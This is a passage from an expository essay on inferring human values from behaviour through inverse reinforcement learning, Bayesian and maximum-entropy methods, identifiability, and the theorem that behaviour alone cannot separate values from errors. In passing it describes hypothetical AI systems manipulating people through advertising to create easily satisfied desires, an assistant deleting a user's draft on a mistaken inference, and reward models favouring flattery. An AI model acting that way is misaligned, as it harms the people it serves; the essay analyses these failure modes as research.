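This calculation does not depend on why the person chose cake. If a craving made all seven choices and the person regretted every one, the answer would still be 98 percent. More data of the same kind would make the error worse, since 70 evenings of cake out of 100 give a ratio of e⁴⁰ in favour of cake. Better starting information would help, but enough of this data would eventually outweigh it. If the learner began at 10 to 1 in favour of the friend, perhaps because the person had said so, the same ten evenings would still leave it about 85 percent confident in cake. The error would not show up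 as a poor fit either, because hypothesis 2 implies cake on 73 percent of evenings, close to the 70 percent observed.

Developers of language models use the same kind of choice model when they learn from pairwise human preferences. A rater sees two answers to a question and picks one. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the rater picks answer A over answer B with probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the reward they want to infer. This is the Boltzmann formula with two actions and β absorbed into r. If raters pick a flattering answer over an accurate one seven times in ten because they enjoy the flattery, the best-fitting reward for the flattering answer is higher than for the accurate one by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

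### Keeping many reward functions in play

The cake calculation is a small case of Bayesian IRL. Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that behaviour usually contains too little information to identify one reward function, so the learner should assign a probability to each. The learner starts with a prior, its probabilities before seeing any behaviour. It multiplies each reward function's prior probability by the likelihood of the observed actions given that reward function, under the Boltzmann model. It then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior, its updated probabilities.

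The prior can encode knowledge about the task. If most situations probably don't matter much, the designer can favour rewards near zero. For computer adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, since, for example, it makes no difference whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure. The prior matters most when behaviour cannot distinguish two reward functions, because the learner's relative confidence in them then depends only on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that when the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm picks the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero. The original method therefore contained an implicit assumption about what people are likely to value.

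A learner that has to act on its posterior does best on average by following the mean reward function. In the cake example, the mean is about 1.98 for cake and 1.02 for the friend, so the learner would order the cake. It would also order the cake if it were only 51 percent confident, even though asking the person would probably be wiser.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 situations. One simulated agent had not quite finished learning and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead, so both made mild errors. Bayesian IRL came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Its main drawback is the computation it needs, because the learner has to work out what good behaviour would be under each candidate reward function it considers. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*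 (2024) makes each step of the search much simpler and extends this kind of sampling to problems where situations vary continuously.

Multiplying the likelihoods also requires the person's policy to stay the same over time and not to depend on earlier events. These assumptions may well fail for appetites. If all seven evenings of cake came from one miserable week, they would be closer to one independent observation than to seven, and the ratio of 55 to 1 would be far too high.

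### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions:

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f)

Here f lists the path's feature counts, such as its miles of motorway and left turns, θ lists the weight on each, and θ · f is the path's total reward. Many probability distributions over paths match a driver's average feature counts. This one has the highest entropy, so it is as spread out as those averages allow and adds no preferences beyond them. It therefore resolves the ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's method.

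The maximum-entropy model and the action-by-action model give different probabilities when paths branch. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B. At A, the driver can take route 3 or a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. In the action-by-action model, a Boltzmann-rational driver compares only the best route available after each turn, so they take route 3 half the time and routes 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each. In the maximum-entropy model, each route has a probability of one third. If a driver used all three routes equally, a learner using the action-by-action model would wrongly infer that the driver disliked route 3.

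To find the weights, the learner starts with a guess, computes the feature counts it implies and compares them with the real ones. If real drivers make fewer left turns than the guess implies, the learner increases the penalty for left turns and tries again. Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features of the roads and turns. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. On average, the maximum-entropy model's predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3 percent for the action-by-action model and 72.4 percent for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route model came from learning the drivers' preferences, and the maximum-entropy model added a smaller but statistically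 significant gain.

IRL can work on a much larger scale. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' route preferences, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Good predictions don't establish that the inferred reward weights are right, even at this scale.

### Ambiguity without any errors

Suppose that people made no mistakes and the learner knew this. Their behaviour would still fit many reward functions.

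Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. In the Boltzmann model, the learner can cancel the change by dividing β by that number. Values of 20 and 10 with β = 0.1 fit the cake evenings exactly as well as 2 and 1 with β = 1. The learner therefore can't tell from choices alone whether someone cares a great deal and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully. This is a serious problem for comparing how much two people care about something.

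Reward functions that differ in more than scale can also have the same best policy. In the bedtime example, putting the phone away is best whenever the rested morning is worth more than about 2.2, so a perfectly rational person who values it at 3 behaves like one who values it at 300. Mistakes would help distinguish these cases. In the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals β times the difference in their total worth, so how often someone makes mistakes indicates how much better the better action is. This works only if the mistakes follow the formula.

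Potential shaping is harder to spot. It moves reward between a situation and the actions that lead to it. Take any function h that gives a number to each situation, and define a new reward function:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next situation) − h(s)

The additions cancel along every path except for a term that depends only on where the person started, so behaviour doesn't change. In the bedtime example, let h be 4 for the rested morning and 0 everywhere else:

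| | Scroll | Put phone away | Rested morning | Tired morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| After shaping | 2 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, scrolling is worth a total of 2 and putting the phone away 3.6 in both rows. But the original row describes someone who wants to be rested, while the shaped row describes someone who enjoys putting the phone away and is indifferent to the morning. They would act differently on a night when a crying baby makes a tired morning certain. The person who wants to be rested would scroll, because scrolling is still worth 2 and putting the phone away is now worth 0. The other person would still put the phone away, because that is still worth 3.6. An assistant that had learned the wrong row would therefore give the right help every normal night but fail on this one.

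In 2018, Fu and colleagues designed a method that tries to learn the shaping term separately and discard it. Rawat and Rust describe how Fu's team tested it on a simulated four-legged ant. After the team disabled two of the ant's legs, an ant trained with an imitation method failed completely, but one trained with the new method's reward function learned to crawl. The method's guarantee applies only if an action taken in a given situation always leads to the same outcome and rewards depend only on the situation. People often care about the action itself, such as keeping a promise, so the guarantee wouldn't cover many human values.

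### The same problem in economics

Economists infer preferences from sequences of choices using dynamic discrete choice models. These models assume that a person always picks the best option, but that only that person can see part of each option's worth. If this hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, the person's choices look random from outside and follow the same exponential formula.

For a one-off choice such as eating cake or calling the friend, the two interpretations give identical probabilities. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the three phone calls are mistakes. In the economists' model, they are evenings when the person had a good reason to call, such as news to share. An assistant that tried to correct the calls would help if they were mistakes but interfere if the person had good reasons, and the choices alone don't show which interpretation is right.

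Economists also find that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and counting the unknowns shows why. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. One solution is to fix the reward of one action in every situation. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, which Rawat and Rust discuss, Lee and colleagues set the value of quitting the story to zero. That seems reasonable for a novel, but less so for putting down a phone if the person feels anxious without it. When the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions in new circumstances.

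Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which an economist sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. For someone who scrolls nine nights out of ten, scrolling gets a reward of about −0.1 and putting the phone away gets about −2.3. This reward function fits the behaviour perfectly and makes the person entirely rational, but it only restates their habits on a logarithmic scale.

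The economist also has to know how much the person discounts the future and what they believe their actions will lead to. Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Under that assumption, De Font-Reaulx's misinformed smoker would seem to care little about their health. Researchers can sometimes assume what people want and infer their beliefs instead. In one study, they assumed that professional tennis players wanted to win, and inferred what the players believed about where to serve.

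Economists accept these assumptions because they want to predict the effects of changes that have no close precedent. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so there was little past variation from which to predict the effect of lowering the tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and simulated a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax. In the simulation, most citizens were better off, tax revenue rose and carbon dioxide emissions fell. Identification is the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls it the defining challenge for econometricians. He suggests that reinforcement learning researchers have worried about it less because they can usually generate as much data as they like in a simulator.

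Rawat and Rust cite work showing that, even when several reward functions fit the observed behaviour, some predictions about new circumstances are the same under all of them. A learner may therefore be able to help in those cases without knowing which reward function is correct.

### What several environments add

The night with the crying baby would be useful for training a learner as well as testing it. With β = 1, both rows of the shaping table imply an 83 percent chance of putting the phone away on normal nights. On the baby's night, the original row implies 12 percent and the shaped row still implies 83, so a few such nights would probably be enough to distinguish them. Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021. If a person follows the exponential choice model, observing them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences can determine their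 rewards up to a constant.

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it matters which environments the learner observes the expert in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose environments from a fixed list. The learner first observes the expert in each one until it has a rough estimate of the rewards. It then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still most uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial phase, the loss from acting on the learned rewards shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the list. In environments outside the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner observes, because none of the listed environments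 revealed the relevant part of the reward function.

In tests on sets of 100 small mazes with three goals of different value, a version of the method that skipped the initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes where every goal was out of reach. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which revealed that it had no preference among the other squares. In a separate test on randomly generated environments that differed in uneven ways, the same version's worst loss in unfamiliar environments was about a third smaller than that of cycling through the list, and about half that of learning from a single environment. When all the environments revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference.

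These experiments used small artificial worlds and an expert that followed the learner's human model exactly, with a known β. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who depart from the model, but with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. A person's life is harder to rearrange than a maze, though a learner could use changes that happen anyway, such as a holiday or a new job. It would also have to assume that the person has the same reward function in every environment, which may often be false if shard theory is right that different contexts activate different learned drives. And if the cake eater has the craving in every environment, a learner that observes more environments will only measure the craving more accurately.

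## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

IRL methods infer a reward function by assuming that their model of the human is right, so if the model treats cravings as preferences, the learner will too. Learning the model from behaviour as well would mean working out a person's biases and values together. Armstrong argues that no learner can do this without further assumptions, because human behaviour is compatible with any values. The proof is in his paper with Mindermann.

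### Any reward function can fit

Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's task as easy as they can. They give the learner a full model of the world and the person's policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The learner only has to split this policy into a reward function, with rewards between −1 and 1, and a planner, which can be any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair fits if the planner, given that reward function, returns exactly the observed policy.

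For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy.

Suppose that someone scrolls every night instead of putting the phone away. Each of these pairs fits:

| Planner | Reward for scrolling | Reward for putting phone away | What the pair implies |
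|---|---|---|---|
| Always scrolls, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | The person values nothing |
| Picks the larger reward | 1 | 0 | The person wants exactly what they do |
| Picks the smaller reward | −1 | 0 | The person wants the opposite and always fails |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Anyone can construct them mechanically from any policy. For a person who faces a thousand situations, the second reward function gives 1 to whatever they do in each one and 0 to everything else. A more believable pair, in which the person values being rested but plans only for tonight, also fits the behaviour.

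Observing the person in more environments doesn't help either, because we can extend each pair in the table to fit whatever the person does there. The night when a crying baby made a tired morning certain could distinguish two reward functions only if we already knew the human model.

A Bayesian learner faces a slightly different form of the problem, because it must assign probabilities to planners before it can work out how likely someone's behaviour is under a given reward function. In the example of seven evenings of cake and three phone calls, a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality became 98 percent confident that the person valued cake more. If it had thought the person equally likely to follow a reversed rule, which favours the worse option by the same margin, then valuing cake more and valuing phone calls more would have explained the evenings equally well. Its confidence would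 have stayed at 50 percent however much cake the person ate. If it had given the reversed rule a probability of only 1 percent, its confidence would have been about 97 percent, and that assumption alone would have kept it from ever rising above 99 percent.

An assistant's regret is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that the assistant's policy earned, both measured by the person's true reward function. If the assistant controls the phone for one night, the largest possible regret is 2, when the right choice is worth 1 and the assistant makes the other one, worth −1. An assistant that knows nothing about the reward function can limit its average regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but it can't guarantee anything lower. More generally, Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever policy a system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of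 the largest possible regret.

This is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones that no human has, so it doesn't predict that a typical learner would do so badly. It also wasn't entirely new. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that their no-free-lunch theorem (a proof that no method works without assumptions about the problem) followed easily from Everitt's, and that their main contribution was the argument about simplicity. Another reviewer objected that ambiguity in reward functions was well known and that existing methods still performed well enough, but this objection is fair only if the aim is to match an expert.

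### Why better prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. In his "easy goal inference problem", a learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

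His reason is that accuracy, the usual standard for improving a model, stops being useful. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. Doing better requires a model of the person's errors, which specifies what to discard. He calls this error model "the main affair". He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, which would leave modelling the errors as the remaining part of the problem.

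Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that writing down how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour. These are judgements about difficulty, not proofs of impossibility. He asks only for a reasonable approximation, and the theorem doesn't rule out that a learner with good assumptions could find one.

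### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit the same data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. This preference seems like it should rule out the planner that always gets things backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns any compatible pair into a program for the policy. If that instruction takes 100 bits, every compatible pair must be at least 999,900 bits long, or it would give a shorter program for the policy. A short addition also turns a program for the policy into a degenerate pair. For the second row of the table, the addition is "give 1 to whatever this policy does, then pick the action with the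 largest reward". If this also takes 100 bits, the degenerate pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long, so it is at most 200 bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

The argument requires a programming language in which these additions are short. Someone could make the correct pair the simplest by far by designing a language in which the single symbol 0 stood for the correct account of human values, but they would need to know that account first.

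Counting running time as well as length doesn't change much. The planner that ignores rewards takes no longer to run than the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to the other degenerate pairs if planners can read the program that computes the reward function. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three pairs in the table, but not a pair whose planner ignores rewards in half of all situations and whose reward function rewards exactly what the person does in the other half.

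If we take a sensible pair of planner and reward function, reverse the planner and negate every reward, the new pair produces the same behaviour and is almost as simple as the old one. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person values from its opposite. Small differences in length can still have a large effect, because a standard simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less likely. But which pair is shorter may depend on something as arbitrary as whether the language's basic operation finds the largest or the smallest number in a list.

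Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair, which people would judge reasonable, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an example of anchoring bias. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The first two degenerate pairs have no errors to describe, and in the third every action is equally wrong. Judgements of rationality also vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour in a 1984 study, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A particular pair therefore seems to contain information that isn't in the policy, about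 whoever made the judgement. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values without finding one.

A serious objection to this part of the argument is that the intended pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour, which is also complex. If the brain contains something like a planner acting on a reward function, the shortest program for the policy might work the same way. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended one, because they would consist of that program plus the extra instructions.

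The best argument for the conjecture that a person's planner and reward function are significantly more complex than their policy concerns biases. The planner and reward function together determine both what the person does and how far each action falls short of what they value, so the pair is at least as complex as the shortest program that produces both. It can be nearly as simple as the policy only if some short calculation derives the person's biases from their behaviour. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is evidence for the conjecture but far from a proof. The result about negated values doesn't depend on the conjecture.

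The objection also compares values with physics, where a degenerate theory would have no initial conditions and a single law listing everything that ever happens. If simplicity is good enough for choosing between physical theories, the objection goes, it should be good enough for values. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that the consequences differ. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires would be silly but harmless, since an engineer who believed it would build the same satellites. Two accounts of a person's values can also make identical predictions, but machines that acted on them would do very different things. A comment on the essay gives the example of an AI that could predict someone perfectly and concludes that they drink coffee by mistake and would prefer to need less of it. Another AI could predict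 the same person just as well but conclude that they avoid heroin by mistake, because they would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it.

### Normative assumptions

Something other than behaviour and simplicity must therefore rule out the heroin theory. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as a value and what counts as an error. The essay *Normative assumptions* defines it more exactly as anything that distinguishes between two pairs that produce the same policy. Since no observation could confirm such an assumption, the essay treats it as part of the definition of a person's values instead of a method for discovering them. A learner can include the assumption in its prior or apply it as an extra update after observing certain events.

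A learner needs normative assumptions to treat expressed regret as evidence of a mistake. When someone who scrolled late into the night says in the morning that they wish they had gone to bed, most people would take the remark that way. A learner without such assumptions would treat it as one more action to explain, perhaps by inferring that the person finds complaining rewarding.

*Normative assumptions* describes a similar case in which someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy when they get the sword and unhappy when they get the phone. If the learner assumes these statements are honest, it can conclude that the person prefers the sword. It still can't conclude that the person is rational, since someone who wanted the sword, tried to lie about it and always failed would say the same things. But if the person also keeps taking steps to get the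 sword, the theory that they are rational becomes the simpler one. Simplicity can therefore help once a normative assumption has fixed what some of the behaviour means.

The assumption about regret has many exceptions. People thank relatives for presents they dislike, and some people regret almost everything they do. A learner would need to know when to trust expressions of regret, and an accurate list of the exceptions might be very complicated. The learner could ask people which regrets are genuine, but it would then be assuming that their answers are reliable. A learner that relied on regret alone might also learn to minimise it, perhaps by keeping people away from any choice they could later regret.

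People readily accept other assumptions of this kind. Almost everyone who hears about the social security numbers regards the effect as a bias, not as evidence that the participants valued paying more when their number was high. It also seems reasonable to assume that values change more slowly than beliefs, so someone who suddenly stops buying a food after a news report has probably learned something about the food. De Font-Reaulx's proposal to infer some values from others relies on a broader assumption, that human values have a rational structure.

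The choice of assumption also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product. One explanation is that the person is rational and wants the product whenever they have seen the advertisement. Another is that their values haven't changed, and the system has led them to act against those values. Both explanations predict the purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that gives even a small probability to the first explanation may expect to gain by manipulating people, if it can give them a desire that is very easy to satisfy.

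### How people infer each other's goals

People infer values from behaviour all the time, which may seem odd if doing so is impossible without special assumptions. A waiter can tell that a customer waving from across the room wants the bill, and a second waiter would probably agree.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* suggests that these assumptions come from the way people understand others, which is partly by using their own minds as a model. Human minds are similar, so this works well and leads different observers to similar conclusions. The method feels simple because people already have the mental machinery for it. Anger feels like a simple explanation of thunder for the same reason, although a full description of an angry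 god would be far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism. A machine without this mental machinery could predict people perfectly and still model them as fully rational.

The essay goes further and claims that a person's preferences are an interpretation that observers choose for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. It compares this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's observer interprets the agent to predict it, whereas a value learner does so to work out what to do for it.

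A commenter called Veedrac objects that they really do prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be factually wrong. They compare preferences to temperature. People can choose whether hotter things get larger or smaller numbers, but whether a kettle is hotter than an ice cube isn't a matter of interpretation. Veedrac seems to be right that the theorem doesn't establish the essay's stronger claim. The theorem concerns what behaviour can reveal, and there could be facts about what people value that behaviour doesn't settle. But a learner would still need some way to discover those facts. If it looked for pleasant feelings, it would find some in the person scrolling at midnight, and would need a reason to give them less weight than that person's regret at breakfast.

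The reply about shared assumptions makes the practical problem look less hopeless. Most people have these assumptions and express them in what they say and write about each other. A language model trained on a lot of human writing has probably learned many of them, so it would likely rate the coffee theory as more plausible than the heroin theory. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because treating people's judgements about values as correct is itself a normative assumption. A machine that relied on this assumption would also reproduce the judgements on which people disagree or are wrong.

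### Looking inside the brain

The theorem covers only evidence from behaviour. Two people who act identically may have different mental processes, and perhaps a learner could infer their values from those processes.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which two exactly opposite goals lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, a full house. Only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand.

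If Alice were a computer program, anyone could check which explanation was right. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the check depends on the labels. It works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really does represent the chance of winning, and neurons don't come with names attached. (With a human Alice, we could also observe her in a game where she knew Bob's cards, but in interpreting that game we would again be relying on our usual assumptions about people.)

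The degenerate pairs can reappear even with a complete diagram of a brain, because somebody has to label its parts. Suppose the diagram had three parts, with two of them feeding into a third that selects actions. A researcher could label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", or swap the labels, without changing the diagram. They could also draw the boundaries so that nearly everything fell inside the action selector and the other two parts only passed signals along. This would be another form of the planner that ignores rewards, and simplicity would tend to favour it because it has fewer boundaries to specify. There may also be no single part that deserves the label "preferences".

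Access to the brain would still be valuable. A scan that showed someone comparing the consequences of two actions would be strong evidence against the theory that they follow a fixed routine. Requirements, such as that preferences change slowly, also become more useful when a learner can test them against individual parts of a mechanism. Enough requirements might leave only one way to label those parts as values, beliefs or biases. Nobody yet knows whether a few requirements would be enough, or whether values, beliefs and biases are too entangled in the brain for even a long list to separate them.

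### Defining goals by competence

Another approach is to define an agent's goal in a way that excludes the degenerate pairs. Under one such definition, a program has a goal to the extent that it is good at achieving it and no simple program would do as well. The definition is applied to a particular goal and a set of beliefs about the world. How intelligently the program pursues that goal is measured by the complexity of the simplest program that achieves it at least as well, given those beliefs, minus the complexity of the goal and of the beliefs.

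Suppose that describing the goal of winning at chess takes 2,000 bits, that the beliefs add nothing, and that the simplest program that wins as often as a certain chess program is 100,000 bits long. The chess program scores 100,000 − 2,000 = 98,000 for the goal of winning. It scores about zero for the goal of doing exactly what it does, because describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the program. Every program, even a trivial one, achieves an empty goal equally well, so the score for that goal is zero. A program that always resigned would do at least as well at losing, so the score for the goal of losing is zero or lower. The definition therefore rules out all three degenerate pairs.

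Some other definitions don't have this advantage. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its decisions. This is useful for testing a goal that someone has already proposed. But if a learner searched through every possible goal, the goal of doing exactly what the person does would predict their decisions extremely well. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) uses the idea of an "as-if agent", a system whose effects on the world are roughly those of rational decisions. Whether something qualifies depends on the observer's chosen theory of rationality, so the definition explicitly includes an assumption that can't be inferred from behaviour.

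The competence-based definition also assumes that agents value what they are good at getting. This is reasonable for chess programs and often for people, whose careers and friendships take skill. The definition may also discount some crude impulses, such as scrolling through a phone all night, since a very simple program could do the same. But it would not recognise that someone values writing a novel if they have always wanted to write one and have never started. It could also well count drinking as a main goal of someone who has hidden their drinking from their family for years, because they have pursued each drink with patience and ingenuity.

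## Modelling a person's errors and what happens when the model is wrong

If behaviour can't reveal a person's errors without further assumptions, one option is to state those assumptions and build the errors into the model of the person. A learner whose model includes Alice's tendency to put off dull work needn't infer from her delays that she doesn't care about it. This works well when the model describes the person's errors correctly, but a wrong model may leave the learner further from the person's values than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether.

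### Ignorance and procrastination

An early example is *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016). Their learner jointly infers what a person wants, what they believe and how they discount the future.

Beliefs matter because people often act on false ones. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew this has to infer another reason for the trip, such as a love of walking. A learner that models beliefs can consider the more likely explanation, that the person wanted a drink and thought the café was open.

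The usual model of inconsistency is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward r that is d days away counts as r / (1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the person is. If k is 1, $110 in 31 days counts as 3.4 and $100 in 30 days as 3.2, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so they take the $100. Someone with an ordinary discount factor would never change their mind in this way.

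Steinhardt and Evans use hyperbolic discounting to model Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last. A simplified version shows how the inference works. Suppose that writing the paper takes one day and costs Alice 1, that finishing it brings a reward R the day after, and that k is 1. If R is 2.5, her options on the first day are:

- work today: −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25
- work tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33

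Alice therefore waits, expecting to work tomorrow. The next day she faces the same comparison and waits again. On the ninth day she can no longer postpone the work, and 0.25 is better than nothing, so she writes the paper. By the same reasoning, she will delay whenever R is below 3 and still work on the last day if R is above 2. From eight days of waiting and one of work, a learner with this model can infer that she values finishing the paper between two and three times as much as she values avoiding the work.

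A learner that assumes Alice is rational instead concludes, after one day of waiting, that R is below 1. If finishing early has a small advantage, a rational Alice would work on the first day if R were above 1 and never work if it were below. When she works on the ninth day, no value of R fits, and the learner can only attribute her behaviour to chance. Steinhardt and Evans found much the same in a full Bayesian version with random noise. After six days, the learner that assumed rationality was very confident that the paper mattered less to Alice than avoiding the work. After the ninth, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

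The better answer depends on the normative assumption that Alice's reluctance to start is an error and not something she values. The same nine days would also be consistent with her enjoying the pressure of a deadline. Modelling the wrong error can also be as harmful as modelling none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student's error is underestimating how long the work would take. A learner that instead attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

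### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour. They represented it with a value iteration network, a neural network designed to imitate value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each location from the values of its neighbours. The network has the same structure but adjustable weights, so it can learn to plan in a biased way. It takes a map and a reward function as input and produces a policy.

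If Shah and colleagues knew the rewards and the behaviour, they could adjust the network's weights until it produced that behaviour. Once they had trained this planner, they could hold its weights fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matched what the person did.

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that behaviour alone can't determine both what a person wants and how they plan, so "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This still can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal from someone who pursues its opposite and always fails, so each of the paper's two methods adds another assumption. One method requires some tasks in which the learner already knows what the person wants, and uses those to learn how the person plans. The other assumes that the person is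 close to optimal. It first trains a neural network planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the inferred rewards together.

They tested both methods on 14-by-14 grids containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Their twelve simulated people included an optimal one, a short-sighted one, two who misjudged risks and two hyperbolic discounters, each with and without random noise. One hyperbolic discounter was naive, like Alice, and gave in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. The other was sophisticated, meaning that it foresaw the temptation and took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid it. Shah and colleagues then measured how much true reward an agent would earn by planning optimally with the inferred rewards:

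| Method | Average reward (% of maximum) |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no starting assumption | 2.6 |

Learning the bias improved scores by seven to ten percentage points over the better of the two standard assumptions. For the noisy naive discounter, learning from known rewards raised the score by more than 20 points, from 77.3 to 98.5 percent.

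Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the reward lost by using a neural network outweighed this benefit. For an optimal person, an exact planner recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered only 87 to 89 percent. Even for the five biased people without noise, an exact planner that wrongly assumed optimality did better than either learned planner. But their conclusion seems too pessimistic for noisy people. The exact planner scored below 10 percent for two of them, and its average across all twelve people was 71.9 percent, well below the learned planners' averages. The networks also date from 2019, and better ones would presumably lose less reward.

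The method with no starting assumption predicted behaviour best, even though it was almost useless for finding out what the person wanted. Shah and colleagues moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted what the optimal person would do next. This method was right 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner.

### When errors carry information

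Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some kinds of irrationality often make a person's rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality does. They started from the equation for rational planning, which defines the value of a situation as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, and changed one part at a time. Replacing "the best" with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality, exaggerating the chance of good outcomes gives optimism, and looking only a few steps ahead gives myopia. They then gave a Bayesian learner the correct model of each simulated person and measured how well it inferred that person's rewards.

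In one test, a driver could either merge between two other cars or overtake by leaving the road. The driver had one of four reward functions, so a learner with no evidence would assign each a probability of 25 percent. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained almost no information, and its score was equivalent to putting a probability of about 25 percent on the true one. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, which raised the learner's score to the equivalent of about 50 percent. The short-sighted driver was worse at driving, but their behaviour was better evidence of what they wanted.

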